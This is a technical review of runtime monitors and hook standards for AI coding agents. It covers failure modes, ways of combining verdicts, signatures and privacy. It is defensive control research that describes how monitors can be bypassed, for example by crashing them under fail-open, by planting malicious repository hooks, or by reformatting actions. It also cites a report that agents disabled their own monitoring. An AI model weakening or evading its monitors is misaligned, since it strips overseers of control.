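- **The host applies the answer in the same way.** After a "deny", the search doesn't run.
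- **The call leaves the same evidence.** The log holds one record of what the agent asked for and what the decision point replied.

Even then the answer may be wrong. If the decision point misreads the rule, every host will agree on the same mistake.

### Shaw's test of four enforcement points

In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested these conditions on Oathpost, an agent control system that Shaw also built. Oathpost can check a tool call in four places: a wrapper around the tool in the agent's own code, a gateway in front of an MCP server, a proxy on the agent's network connection, and a coding agent's pre-tool hook. All four get their decisions from the same policy decision point.

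The test used 1,540 cases that the decision point could evaluate. Shaw wrote 180 of them for Oathpost's test suite, and a program generated the other 1,360 by varying details that software often reads inconsistently, such as look-alike characters and different ways of writing the same network address. The wrapper served as the baseline because it could carry every case. For each of the other paths, Shaw recorded the query sent to the decision point and the response, and placed a dummy tool behind the enforcement point to show whether the call went through.

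| Cases that each path could carry | All cases | MCP gateway | Network proxy | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about the destination | 859 | 3 | 831 | 3 |
| Rules about whom the agent acts for | 336 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| All other rules | 345 | 334 | 334 | 330 |
| **Total** | **1,540** | **345** | **1,173** | **347** |

In all 1,865 comparisons, the path that could carry the case gave the same decision as the wrapper, for the same reasons, and left exactly one matching record. The generated tests also found a few inputs that the hook path never checked against the policy.

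The gateway could not carry 1,195 cases, the hook 1,188 and the proxy 367, because the path had no way to present a fact that the case depended on. Most of the gateway's and the hook's missing cases came from how Shaw set up the code that fed them the cases. For example, this code presented every tool to the hook as an MCP tool, although Oathpost's hook can read a file path or web address when a coding agent uses its own file and fetch tools. Based on the source code, Shaw attributes 878 of the gateway's missing cases and 857 of the hook's to choices like this, but nobody has tested those paths with a better setup.

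The enforcement points themselves account for the rest of the gap. None of the three can report when the caller's credential expires, and an ordinary web request has no field for the person the agent is acting for.

The perfect agreement is encouraging but not very surprising, because one person wrote all four enforcement points and they share a decision point that ignores which path a call came from. Under a contract such as AARTS, different companies would write the code that reports each call, and they would interpret the specification differently. Shaw's cases were also synthetic, and no real coding agent took part. The results provide almost no evidence about rules on destinations at the hook and the gateway, because each path carried only three of those 859 cases.

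Shaw also measured how long a decision took:

| Path | Median | Slowest 10% took at least |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | 39.5 ms | 52.5 ms |
| Hook | 43.9 ms | 56.8 ms |
| Network proxy | 54.7 ms | 73.9 ms |
| MCP gateway | 91.8 ms | 113.8 ms |

At the median speeds, checking 20 tool calls would add between 0.8 and 1.8 seconds to a task. These times come from one laptop and include writing the log record, but the hook's figure excludes the time a coding agent takes to start it. Oathpost applies fixed rules, and a monitor that uses a language model to reach a verdict would probably take much longer.

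### Missing facts and irrelevant facts

In one of Shaw's results, the paths agree but the rule still gives no protection. Suppose a company allows its agent to contact only the company's own servers. A call to a calculator has no destination, so the rule is irrelevant. A web page fetched through an MCP gateway has a destination, but the decision point doesn't receive it if nobody has configured the gateway to report it.

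Oathpost marks the rule "not applicable" for both calls and lets them through. This is the expected result in two test-suite cases, and the wrapper, the gateway and the hook all produce it, so a test that checked only for consistency would pass. The log records that the rule didn't apply, which lets an investigator find the gap afterwards. Shaw suggests finding it earlier with a check at deployment that lists, for each rule, the enforcement points that can trigger it.

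The designers of XACML, an older standard for access rules, faced the same problem. According to a 2007 message on the mailing list of OASIS, which publishes XACML, a missing fact normally counts as an empty set. If a rule's applicability depends on that fact, the result is "not applicable" rather than an error. Whoever writes the rule can prevent this by marking the fact as required. The sender of the message was checking a complaint from a participant in interoperability work that the standard seemed ambiguous about such errors. Apache's code repository includes an XACML test case for a rule without that mark, so there is precedent for a conformance test for this problem.

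Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents handles missing fields in two different ways. In the Agent Control Specification, if the manifest points the library to a nonexistent field for the tool's name, the library blocks the call, according to Microsoft's tutorial. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* instead requires that a condition on a missing field count as false and raise no error, so a rule that denies every agent whose identifier is not "admin" would not fire for an agent with no identifier.

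*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EBL-Core, a specification that classifies each piece of evidence a policy requires as valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence. Only valid evidence can support an "allow". Nobody may fill in a missing value during the check, because the completed request counts as a new one and needs its own decision.

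A contract for hosts also needs to distinguish facts that are unavailable from the many that don't apply to a given action. It could require the host to mark each fact as present, not applicable or unavailable. A company could then block a web request whose destination is unavailable and still allow the calculator, which has no destination. *AARTS* has no such marks, so an empty list of artifacts may mean that a command contains nothing of interest or that the host didn't parse it. Similarly, if the field for changes to the user's prompt is absent, it may mean that nobody changed the prompt or that the host doesn't track changes.

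The marks would help only if hosts used them correctly. A host that labelled every unreported destination "not applicable" would bring back the original problem, and its events would look complete.

### Faults that leave the decision unchanged

Shaw also deliberately introduced faults into the enforcement points to see whether the tests would detect them. One fault removed a call's arguments from the request sent to the decision point. An early NVIDIA adapter for the Agent Control Standard had the same fault.

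In the filings example, a search for 20 results is within the limit, so the decision is "allow" whether or not the number arrives. A test that compares only decisions would miss the fault, and the company might discover it only when a search for 500 results went through. Shaw ran 217 cases with dropped arguments. In 97 of them the answers matched the baseline, and only comparing the recorded question with the original call revealed the loss. Dropping the destination from the proxy's requests was even harder to detect from the answers. Comparing answers caught 46 of 131 cases, while checking the recorded question caught all of them.

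The recorded question and the log are therefore part of the test as well as material for later investigations. According to *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), another paper on Oathpost, each log record contains the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version, and an identifier that matches the record to its request. A tester can use the identifier to look for requests without a record and records that don't match what the agent asked.

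The test suite detected faults of this kind in all 2,660 combinations of fault and case where they could have had an effect. But the faults came from the suite's own self-test, so a perfect score was expected. Shaw also made 149 small changes to the source code of the enforcement points, and the suite's standard cases missed 73 of them. Some of those changes were harmless, but one deleted the field that records whose authority the agent is acting on, which generated cases caught.

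### The same action written differently

Oathpost's rules are ordinary code, so the same facts always produce the same answer. Many monitors instead use a language model as a guard to judge whether an action is safe, and its judgment may depend on how the action is written. The same hotel booking can reach the guard as a typed call, with a tool name and labelled arguments, or as a line in a shell command. The host and its tools determine which form the guard receives.

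*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) measured how the format of an action affects the verdicts of eleven guards. The researchers took 1,220 actions from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and used a program to rewrite each typed call as Python code and as a shell command. The program then converted each version back and checked that it had recovered the original tool and arguments exactly. The user's request and the earlier conversation stayed the same, so any change in the verdict came from the format or from random variation, which the researchers measured separately.

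Five of the guards were models trained specifically to judge agents. The table compares them with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model.

| Guard | Safe actions blocked as typed calls | Safe actions blocked as shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 8% | 29% |
| StepGuard | 4% | 4% |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | 67% |
| Safiron | 16% | 63% |
| AgentDoG | 63% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 1% |

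Four of the five specialised guards became much stricter, with increases of 21 to 47 percentage points. ShieldAgent, Safiron and AgentDoG were designed to judge whole sequences of actions or plans and did badly here from the start, so their figures are mainly evidence of instability. TS-Guard is more worrying because it was accurate on typed calls. A company that chose it for its benchmark score and attached it to a coding agent could find it blocking more than a quarter of harmless commands. StepGuard and the best general-purpose models barely changed, so the problem isn't inevitable.

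The agent's explanation of what it was doing also affected the guards' decisions. Removing it raised AgentDoG's rate of blocking safe actions by 12 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 3 points. Of the three hosts compared earlier, only Cursor lists the model's own comment among the data it sends with a command. A guard attached to both Cursor and Codex could therefore judge the same command differently on each host, even if both reported the command itself perfectly.

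A contract can reduce these differences but probably not remove them. *AARTS* gives tools common category names, but it also requires hosts to pass on the data in exactly the form the agent used. This preserves evidence that a careless conversion might destroy, but the vendor then has to make its guard work with every form. Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the effect with a 40-line parser that turned each shell command back into the original typed call. This worked because they had generated the commands from typed calls, so the parser wouldn't work on an arbitrary script an agent wrote.

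*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) avoids the problem by applying the policy to an action's effect. An agent might give someone read access to a code repository through a dialog box, a command or an API call. The paper's system translates each request into a common description, including who is acting, the operation, the resource and the recipient, so that equivalent requests get the same decision. The system doesn't let the agent reuse an approval through a different interface, because a command may have different default settings from the dialog box. In tests, an independent checker rejected all 720 deliberately faulty versions of the translators.

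The drawback is that somebody has to register every route in advance and write a translator for it. The reference version covers 60 routes for 12 kinds of effect, and Zhu and Wang don't claim it can interpret arbitrary programs. The design suits an application with a fixed set of operations, such as payments or permissions, much better than a coding agent with a shell.

### What a conformance test for hosts should contain

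*AARTS* lists the hooks and tool types that each level requires but gives no procedure for testing them. Microsoft's conformance tests check that its .NET and Rust libraries return identical verdicts for the same snapshot. These tests begin after the host has built the snapshot, so they can't detect whether the host left something out. A test for hosts has to begin with a known action and follow it to its effect.

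EBL-Core, from Wu and colleagues, is a good starting point. It covers the last step before an action, where an approval must apply to one exact action and work only once. In their example, a company approves a transfer of 7,500 units of a digital currency to Alice. If somebody changes the recipient to Bob, the system must reject the old approval. Their test plan includes valid, invalid, borderline and malformed requests, changes made after approval, and simultaneous attempts to use one approval.

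The paper's own software passed all 34 fixed cases and 15 checks on how approvals are issued, used and cancelled. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous requests tried to use a single approval, and exactly one succeeded. This is early evidence, since the software covers one kind of transfer and the same team wrote both the part that decides and the part that verifies. Even so, the tests showed the two parts giving different reasons for rejecting a request with an empty target. One classed it as malformed, and the other as a mismatch with what the user had authorised. Implementations of the same specification by two different companies would probably disagree more often.

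Combined with Shaw's methods, the plan could become a test for hosts along these lines:

| Test | What the tester does | The host fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Triggers the same action through each tool that can perform it | An event is absent, or its record differs from the action |
| Missing facts | Triggers an action whose destination the host can't determine | The host marks the destination "not applicable" |
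| Odd input | Uses empty, very long, malformed and borderline values | The action runs and the monitor never received the question |
| Verdicts | Returns each permitted reply in turn | A dummy tool runs after "deny", or runs the original command after "modify" |
| Late changes | Alters the command after the monitor has approved it | The altered command runs without a new check |
| Repeated use | Tries to use one approval several times at once | The action runs more than once |
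| Evidence | Matches every attempted action to the log | An action has no record, or has two that conflict |

The tester should script the tool calls, as guardscope does, and use a monitor that applies fixed rules. With a guard like those in the ToolRosetta study, either the host or the guard could cause a difference in verdicts. Vendors can test their guards separately by giving them the same action in each form that hosts use.

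Somebody other than the adapter's author should write the expected results, working from the specification. Otherwise the tests can repeat the author's mistake, as they did with the first adapters for the Agent Control Standard. Shaw found a similar weakness in Oathpost, which runs every request through two separately written rule engines and returns no decision if they differ on which rules fail. The engines share some code, and five of the faults Shaw introduced there made both give the same wrong answer. Only comparing the answers with the written expected results revealed those faults.

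The test result should list the facts that the host can't report, because a host could pass every test on tool calls and still be useless for a rule about destinations. Shaw's suite already reports such cases separately, with a reason for each, and never counts them as agreement. A company could compare the list with its own policies before choosing a host.

The levels in AARTS mostly measure how many events a host reports, while those in EBL-Core measure how strong the guarantee is for each action. EBL-Core's Level 0 requires only a clear decision, Level 1 ties the decision to one exact action, and Level 2 makes the approval expire and work only once. Level 3 adds a published set of tests and an independently specified verifier. A label for hosts would need both kinds of information, because a host can report 20 kinds of event and still let a command change after approval.

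Passing the tests would not prove that every action goes through a hook, which is the question guardscope addresses. A pass would also apply only to the version tested. Codex doubled its number of hook events within months, so the tests would have to be rerun with each release. An outside tester would need the vendor's cooperation to rerun them on agents hosted on the vendor's own servers.

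## Whether an agent should stop when its monitor fails

A host can handle every verdict correctly and still run a dangerous command when no verdict arrives. The monitor may have crashed, the network may be down, or the host may be unable to interpret the reply. The host must then either allow the action unchecked or block an action that is probably harmless. The four specifications differ on what it should do.

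| Specification | After a failure | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| AARTS | The action proceeds and the host logs the failure | Every host must offer a setting that blocks instead |
| Agent Control Standard | The action proceeds, with an audit record | A deployment can choose to block |
| Agent Control Specification | The library returns "deny" | None |
| AARM | The action may not run unchecked | None in the requirements |

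The Agent Control Standard's rule comes from the notes on its adapters, in which bar-capsule cites section 6.4 of the standard. The guardian sends the rule when it answers the host's greeting. The host therefore has the rule if the guardian fails later in the session, but a host that can't reach the guardian at the start never receives it and needs a rule of its own.

Resilient Cyber's *AARM and the Case for Standardizing* states AARM's position firmly, listing "No fail-open mode that bypasses policy evaluation" among its tests. Errico's paper has the same ban but doesn't apply it consistently.

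*AARTS* is also inconsistent. Its main rule lets a company choose whether hosts fail open or closed, but a passage on engines that run as a separate process has hosts fail open after a crash, without mentioning that choice. This is probably shorthand for the default, but a developer who took it literally would ignore a company's decision to fail closed. At start-up, if the engine doesn't support the host's version of AARTS, the host must not send it any events. The draft doesn't specify whether a fail-closed host should then refuse to run tools, so a routine update could leave a company that had chosen to fail closed without a monitor.

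### The case for each default

The main argument for failing open is that people remove tools that stop their work. Sullivan, whose employer Speakeasy sells hook-based monitoring, writes in *What are AI agent hooks?* that "visibility that breaks the agent gets removed." A developer blocked by a broken monitor may delete the hook, and the company then also loses the checks that were working. Elastic kept its Cursor script from blocking anything for much the same reason. The argument is plausible, but neither Sullivan nor Elastic measured how often developers do this. Most hosts fail open by default, but some, such as Cursor, have a setting that blocks instead, so Sullivan's claim that every provider fails open is too broad.

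The AARTS draft itself gives the best argument for failing closed, which is that in fail-open mode, an attacker who can crash or overload the engine bypasses all protection. It recommends failing closed where the threat is higher. An attacker doesn't need access to the monitor's server to do this, because one who has misled the model can influence the commands the monitor reads. bar-capsule's security review found that searching a very long command for dangerous patterns could tie up the monitor, so the example guardian now denies any command over 8 KiB without searching it.

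Failing open also hides setup mistakes. An early version of the Claude Code adapter let an action proceed when a guardian that required signed messages rejected an unsigned one. The adapter logged this the same way as a brief guardian outage. A company with a missing key could have run for weeks with no calls checked, and the log entries would have looked like network trouble. A fail-closed host would have revealed the problem by blocking the first command. bar-capsule added a field for the cause of each failure.

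The adapters' history suggests that the standard's default, "proceed", is hard to keep in practice. bar-capsule first had the adapters block after a failure, then switched them to "proceed" to match the standard. The installers added later for Claude Code and Cursor override that default at hooks that can stop an action, such as the one before a tool call. But the first Claude Code and Cursor adapters treated only an unreachable guardian as a failure. Lambros, the reviewer, pointed out that a misspelled verdict, or even one with a trailing space, let the action through.

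### An illustration with 10,000 tool calls

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and the monitor fails on 0.5% of them. The hosts can either fail open and let those 50 calls a day run unchecked, or fail closed and block them, even though nearly all are harmless.

The better choice depends on three quantities: the chance *p* that a call is one the monitor should have stopped, the harm *H* if such a call runs, and the cost *B* of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is cheaper on average when

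*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If blocking a call wastes $10 of a developer's time and a harmful call leaks a password at a cost of $100,000, blocking is better when more than about one call in 10,000 is harmful. If the worst result is a $1,000 repair, the threshold rises to about one in 100. So the same company could reasonably block unchecked package installs and allow unchecked reads of project files.

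This calculation assumes that monitor failures are unrelated to what the agent is doing. In the next table, one call in 10,000 is harmful, or one a day, and the cause of the failures varies.

| Cause | Fail-open | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered faults | A harmful call gets through about once in 200 days | 50 blocked calls a day |
| One outage of seven minutes a day | The same average, but every call in those minutes is unchecked | Agents can't use tools for seven minutes |
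| An attacker who disables the monitor for each harmful call | A harmful call gets through every day | The harmful calls are blocked, but the attacker can also halt ordinary work |

If an attacker can time the monitor's failures, failing open becomes 200 times as dangerous, even if the overall failure rate barely changes. If the agent fails closed, the same attacker can disrupt the company but not steal from it.

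Scattered faults are the easiest to fix. If the host retries each failed check once, and retries also fail 0.5% of the time, the 50 failures a day fall to one every four days. A retry doesn't help much in a longer outage or an attack. But it removes much of the nuisance that makes developers dislike failing closed, and the remaining failures are the ones where an unchecked call is most worrying. AARTS doesn't provide for retries.

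A blocked agent also needs to know why it was blocked. Models often respond to a denial by trying another way to do the same thing, which is wrong when the monitor is just restarting. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification reserves the prefix `runtime_error:` for denials caused by a failure, and policies may not use it. A host could use the prefix to tell the agent to wait, and an investigator could use it to distinguish failures from forbidden actions.

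Blocking isn't always the safe choice, though. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, the library checks an email before the agent sends it and checks the tool's result afterwards. If only the second check fails, the host withholds the result even though the email has already gone. The agent might conclude that sending failed and send the email again.

### How long to wait

A slow monitor counts as failed once it exceeds a timeout. AARTS recommends timeouts of five seconds for tool calls and ten for session-wide events. Five seconds is generous for fixed rules, which took about a tenth of a second or less in most of Shaw's measurements. A monitor that consults a language model could come much closer to the limit, and many of its answers could then arrive too late during busy periods.

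Long timeouts weaken the case for failing open. If the monitor hangs, an agent that makes 20 tool calls waits a total of 100 seconds under the AARTS recommendation, and none of the calls is checked. With Claude Code's default limit of ten minutes for a hook script, a single hung check could stop the agent for longer than many outages would. A host that fails open can therefore still halt the company's work, without the protection of failing closed.

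The AARTS draft also has two rules for when the engine times out. One requires the host to apply the company's chosen failure policy. The other lets the host continue with a warning at five hook points, including the one for tool results. Under the second rule, a web page with malicious instructions could reach the model even on a fail-closed host because the engine took six seconds to read it. The second rule is probably meant as an exception to the first, but the draft doesn't explain how the two relate.

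### When "ask" has nobody to answer

A working monitor can still return a verdict that the host can't act on. The verdict "ask" needs a user to respond, but an agent that runs overnight or in a build system may not have one. Under AARTS, such a host is to treat "ask" as "deny". At the Basic level, a host may do this even when a user is present.

In May, Codex responded to an "ask" by running the command. Denying the command is safer, but it removes the middle option. If a monitor returns "ask" for 2% of actions, a developer at their desk gets an occasional question, but an overnight job of 200 tool calls gets about four blocked steps, any of which might ruin the job. A vendor whose customers complain about failed jobs therefore has a reason to return "allow" in doubtful cases, and interactive users would then lose a useful warning too. No study has tested whether vendors do this.

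The rule also undermines the sensitivity settings that AARTS suggests for engines. The "permissive" setting changes "deny" to "ask" for most suspicious actions. On a host without a user, the rule changes each "ask" back to "deny", so the agent is blocked as often as before.

An engine could adapt to whether anyone was available, but no mandatory AARTS field provides this information. The closest is an optional label for whether a prompt came from a keyboard or an automated source, at a hook point that only Comprehensive hosts must support. A mandatory field at the start of the session would be a simple fix.

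A better solution is to ask somebody elsewhere, as Microsoft's "escalate" verdict does. The approver might not respond in time, so the request also needs a deadline. Agno's *Timeout*, documentation for an agent framework, describes workflows that set a deadline for the human response and apply a configured result if none arrives. The NVIDIA adapter for the Agent Control Standard is simpler and turns both "ask" and "defer" into "deny".

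### Two monitors and one event

A company may attach several monitors to the same event, such as one that looks for malicious packages and another that looks for leaks of customer data. The AARTS draft contains two different rules for combining their verdicts. Its section on verdicts applies the strictest verdict, with "deny" taking precedence over "ask", and "ask" over "allow". The default in its section on multiple hooks is to block only if every hook returns "deny".

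| Package monitor | Data monitor | If the strictest wins | Under the default for multiple hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Allow | Deny | Allow |
| Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Ask | Ask | Ask | Allow, on a literal reading |
| Deny | Crashes; host fails open | Deny | Allow |
| Allow | Crashes; host fails closed | Deny | Allow, although the failure rule requires a block |

In the first row, an agent tries to install the invented package. The package monitor detects the danger, the data monitor finds no customer data, and the default lets the install run. In the fourth row, one monitor crashes, and a fail-open host counts the crash as "allow", which overrides the other monitor's correct denial. In the last row, the company has chosen to have failures block the action, but a single "allow" overrides that choice.

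The two rules are consistent if "signals" means the results that a single engine combines before it replies, such as a pattern match and a reputation check, and the other rule applies between separate hooks. The first rule's placement supports this reading, since it appears beside advice on how an engine should set its confidence thresholds. But the draft never states the distinction, and a host developer who read only the section on verdicts would build the opposite behaviour.

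Even on the consistent reading, the default is poor for security. Its stated purpose is to keep new hooks from unexpectedly blocking work. Suppose two monitors with independent errors each catch 90% of attacks and wrongly block 1% of safe actions. If either can block an action, 1% of attacks get through and about 2% of safe actions are stopped. Requiring both to agree stops almost no safe actions but lets 19% of attacks through. Monitors that look for different things do far worse when both must agree, because they rarely deny the same action.

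AARTS lets hosts offer a strict setting, under which any "deny" blocks the call, and a majority setting, which doesn't clearly settle a disagreement between two monitors. Strict merging is the better default for security monitors, and it also prevents a logging hook that always replies "allow" from overriding another monitor's "deny". However, it makes the failures of fail-closed monitors add up. In the earlier illustration, two such monitors with independent faults would block about 100 calls a day, compared with 50 for one.

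Microsoft mostly avoids the problem by giving each point in its Agent Control Specification exactly one policy. Several classifiers can supply evidence to that policy, which produces a single verdict from their findings. For Microsoft's wider Agent Governance Toolkit, the *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* defines "allow" as permission from every policy evaluated and "deny" as a block by at least one.

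Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, also lets one handler block an action, but the first "deny" prevents the remaining handlers from running. This saves time, though a later monitor that keeps a history would have no record of the attempt. AARTS requires the host to send the event to every hook, which is better for investigations.

### Rules that vary by action

Unchecked calls vary widely in the harm they can do, so a single failure rule for a whole host will be wrong for some of its actions. Under AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide*, from a small agent-security project, the system blocks actions that change something or carry high risk whenever it can't confirm they are safe. Only low-risk reads may continue with reduced checking, and only where the guide explicitly allows it.

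Among the four specifications, none requires this, and they leave different amounts of room for it:

- **AARTS** requires a configurable policy but doesn't specify whether it can differ between tools. A host could offer that and comply, but a company can't count on finding it.
- **The Agent Control Standard** has one value in its greeting. bar-capsule's installer for Claude Code nevertheless sets the rule for each hook, blocking after a failure for tool calls and user prompts and continuing for tool results and notifications.
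- **Microsoft's Agent Control Specification** returns "deny" for every failure, whether the agent was reading a file or deleting one.
- **AARM** forbids unchecked actions of any kind. It appears to allow a simpler backup check, since its ban covers only modes that bypass evaluation.

A backup check is often better than either stopping or continuing by default. Sullivan recommends keeping fast, fixed rules in a script on the developer's machine, where they work offline, and sending events to a central service for slower analysis. If the central service fails, the script can still block `rm -rf` and known secrets. The host then needs a failure rule only for actions the script's rules don't cover, such as installing an unfamiliar package.

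Some hosts already allow finer settings. Docker gives each hook in its agent configuration its own timeout and error setting. Cursor has separate hooks for shell commands and file reads, so a company can block unchecked commands and let unchecked reads continue. bar-capsule's installer turns on the fail-closed settings in both Cursor and the adapter, because the adapter can handle a missing guardian but can't return "deny" after it crashes. Cursor's setting also treats an empty reply as a failure. The adapter had used empty replies to approve prompts, so it had to start sending an explicit approval.

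A failure rule based on AARTS's tool categories would be more portable than one based on each host's hooks. When the monitor fails, the rule could block `package_install` calls and allow `file_read` calls. But a host that labels `npm install` as `shell` would apply the wrong rule, and with the monitor offline, nothing else would catch the mistake. Until hosts classify commands reliably, a company that wants to block unchecked installs has to block unchecked shell commands as well.

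## How far host and monitor must trust each other

Failure settings deal with a monitor that crashes or answers late. They don't help if a working host sends false reports or ignores a "deny", or if an attacker takes over the monitor.

For every action, the monitor relies on the host to report the facts and then to carry out the verdict, as in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification. If the host omits a fact or runs a call that the monitor denied, the monitor's own records still look normal. Only a separate record, such as one from the kernel, could expose the problem.

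The host probably faces the greater risk. A monitor can receive prompts, source code and passwords, and it can stop an agent's work. On hosts that accept rewritten commands, an attacker who controls the monitor could replace any command on every machine that uses the monitor. *AARTS* doesn't allow rewriting, but it lets an engine add text to a conversation that the host has just shortened. The engine can have that text placed among the system-level instructions, so a hijacked engine could give the agent orders.

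The risk also depends on where the engine runs. An engine inside the host's process can read the host's memory, even if each event contains only a few fields, and a bug in the engine can crash the host. An engine in a separate process on the same machine usually runs under the developer's account, so it can open the developer's files. A remote engine receives only what the host sends, but that data leaves the machine.

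### Hooks that arrive with a project

Hook settings can carry an attack because a hook is a command that the host runs with the user's permissions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's project settings, including hooks, are stored in the code repository, so they reach everyone who works on it. A team can use this to give all its members the same monitor, but anyone who can change the repository can also add a malicious hook.

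MintMCP's *Claude Code hooks security* describes CVE-2025-59536, a vulnerability with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. It let session-start hooks from a malicious repository run before the user confirmed that they trusted the project.

*AARTS* requires hosts to treat hook files from repositories as untrusted and to warn users about them. It doesn't require the warning to come before the first hook runs, and the vulnerability let a hook run first. Even a timely warning may achieve little if users accept it as readily as they accept other prompts. Under the draft's default for combining hooks, a malicious hook can also cancel the monitor's "deny" without attacking the monitor, by always replying "allow".

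A second rule protects existing hooks. The host must make users aware of any hook changes they didn't make themselves, whether these came from another program, a repository update, a plugin or the agent, and should ask them to acknowledge each change before it takes effect. This makes it harder to remove a monitor unnoticed, but the notice goes only to the user, who may be asleep during an overnight job or may want the monitor gone. The draft has no hook point for notifying the engine or the security team, although Claude Code has a `ConfigChange` event.

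Codex skips a changed hook until the user reviews it. This blocks malicious edits, but it also suspends a genuine monitor after a routine edit.

The `strip_hooks` reply, which keeps a skill from registering hooks, gives limited protection. The draft only recommends that hosts follow it, and the skill's text can still contain instructions for the agent to change its settings. Plugins have no equivalent, so an engine can block one hook in a plugin only by rejecting the whole plugin.

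### Proving who sent a message

An attacker who can get between the host and the monitor could change a report or answer "allow" in the monitor's place. *AARTS* includes the security of this channel in its scope and requires it for remote engines, but the section it cites, 10.1, covers only hook files from repositories. The version check at start-up doesn't secure the channel either, because the engine sends an identifier without proving it.

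A company can add TLS, the encryption that secure websites use. If the host and the engine both have certificates, they can verify each other, and nobody in between can alter a message. But two vendors that follow *AARTS* could make different choices here and be unable to connect.

The Agent Control Standard goes further and requires signatures in its core. In bar-capsule's adapters, the host and the guardian share a secret *K*, from which they derive a separate key for each session *s*:

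k*ₛ* = HKDF(*K*, *s*)

The sender then attaches a code to each message *m*:

σ = HMAC(k*ₛ*, *m*)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and HMAC produces a code that nobody can feasibly calculate without the key. The receiver recalculates the code and rejects the message if the two differ. The guardian also rejects any request whose identifier it has already received in the session and, by default, any request whose timestamp is more than five minutes off. These checks prevent an attacker from recording a request and successfully sending it again.

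The first adapters had no signatures. Their documentation relied on the connection instead, but Lambros pointed out in review that the standard doesn't accept a secure connection as a substitute. Signing then introduced a new fault, in which a badly formed signature crashed the guardian's check instead of failing it. bar-capsule fixed both the missing signatures and the crash.

A valid signature proves that the sender had the key, but not that the message is true. The early NVIDIA adapter that left the text of shell commands out of its reports could have signed every report correctly. A signed "deny" also cannot force the host to obey.

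The shared secret also has weaknesses. The adapter won't read the secret from a file that other accounts on the machine can open, but an agent usually runs under the same account as the adapter, so it could probably open the file too. If a company uses one secret for all its hosts, anyone who steals it can derive the key for any session. And because the host and the guardian can both produce the same signature, a signed log doesn't prove which of them wrote a disputed message.

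Public-key signatures would fix the last problem, because the sender signs with a private key and everyone else can only verify the signature. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF, requires them for records of agents' decisions. Its receipts leave out prompts and other raw content, so an auditor can verify a decision without reading anyone's conversation. As with AARM's receipts, the operator can still fail to produce one.

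### Settings that only an administrator can change

Warnings and signatures don't help much if the developer, or an agent with the developer's permissions, can switch the monitor off. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. This is a good reason to keep a monitor's settings out of the agent's reach.

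Claude Code lets a company do this with managed settings, which override user and project settings. One of them, `allowManagedHooksOnly`, blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins. According to PromptArmor's *Managed settings for Claude and Codex*, it still allows hooks that a developer builds in with Anthropic's toolkit and hooks from plugins that the administrator has forced on. This is much stronger than the warning in *AARTS*, because the user has nothing to approve. *AARTS* has a label for components that an administrator manages, but it doesn't require hosts to offer such a setting.

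Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* shows that Claude Code treats the lock on user-added hooks as on even if an administrator gives it an invalid value. If the `hooks` setting that contains the monitor's own hook is invalid, however, Claude Code drops it with a warning and enforces the other settings. A typing error could therefore leave a machine where users can't add hooks and the company's monitor isn't running.

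A company can also disable its monitor by accident if it manages settings in two places. Claude Code normally uses only the highest-ranked source of managed settings. Suppose the security team installs the monitor through a file on each machine, and another team later sets a default model in Anthropic's online console. Claude Code then ignores the file, including the monitor's hook, and shows no warning, although its `/status` command names the skipped source. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can choose to merge the sources instead.

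Three other limits are harder to remove:

- A developer with administrator rights on the machine can edit the managed file. An agent that obtains those rights could do the same.
- Sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read the managed file either, so the company has to deliver its policy for them from Anthropic's servers.
- The settings apply only to Claude Code. A developer can use another agent, and the company would need a lock there too.

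Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains that Claude Code asks developers in interactive sessions to approve any hooks delivered from the central server, because hooks run shell commands. This protects developers from an attacker who has taken over the company's console, but it also means the monitor needs approval from the person it will watch.

### What a full prompt gives away

A lock controls who can remove the monitor, but it also makes it harder for employees to object to what the monitor reads. From the Standard level up, *AARTS* requires the complete prompt, which for a coding agent can include source code, a configuration file containing a password, or a customer's email. The engine receives the prompt again before each model request, so if the agent reads a password early in a long task, the engine may receive that password dozens of times.

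The draft requires the whole prompt and only recommends a separate field for the user's words. Reversing these would be better for privacy. As written, a host can't meet the Standard level by sending just the user's request, even if the engine needs nothing else.

Its rules on secrets are also incomplete and inconsistent. Hosts must remove secrets from the description of the machine at session start and must keep them out of logs, but no rule covers the prompt or a tool's input. When a host lists a password as an artifact, one passage recommends masking it, while another requires the host to pass on every artifact exactly as the agent wrote it.

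The main protection bans engines from sending prompts, tool inputs or tool outputs to outside services "without explicit user consent and disclosure". This rule is sensible for a person using an agent at home, but it has two gaps. It applies to the engine, but when the engine is remote, the host sends the data, and the draft then requires only that somebody address the privacy implications. The draft also has no field for recording consent, so the host can't pass the user's decision to the engine.

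### Who consents at work

*AARTS* doesn't define "user", and in a company the word could mean the developer or the employer. If developers decide whether to accept the monitor, any of them can work without it. If the employer decides, developers have no say in whether the monitor reads their prompts. A prompt may also contain information about customers, who aren't users in either sense.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for handling personal data, and a developer's consent counts only if it is freely given. European regulators consider that employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so an employer would more often rely on its legitimate interest in security, which it must balance against employees' privacy. The employer must also tell employees about the monitoring, collect no more data than it needs, and have a contract with any vendor that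 handles the data on its behalf. If the monitoring poses a high risk to employees, the employer must carry out a formal assessment before it begins.

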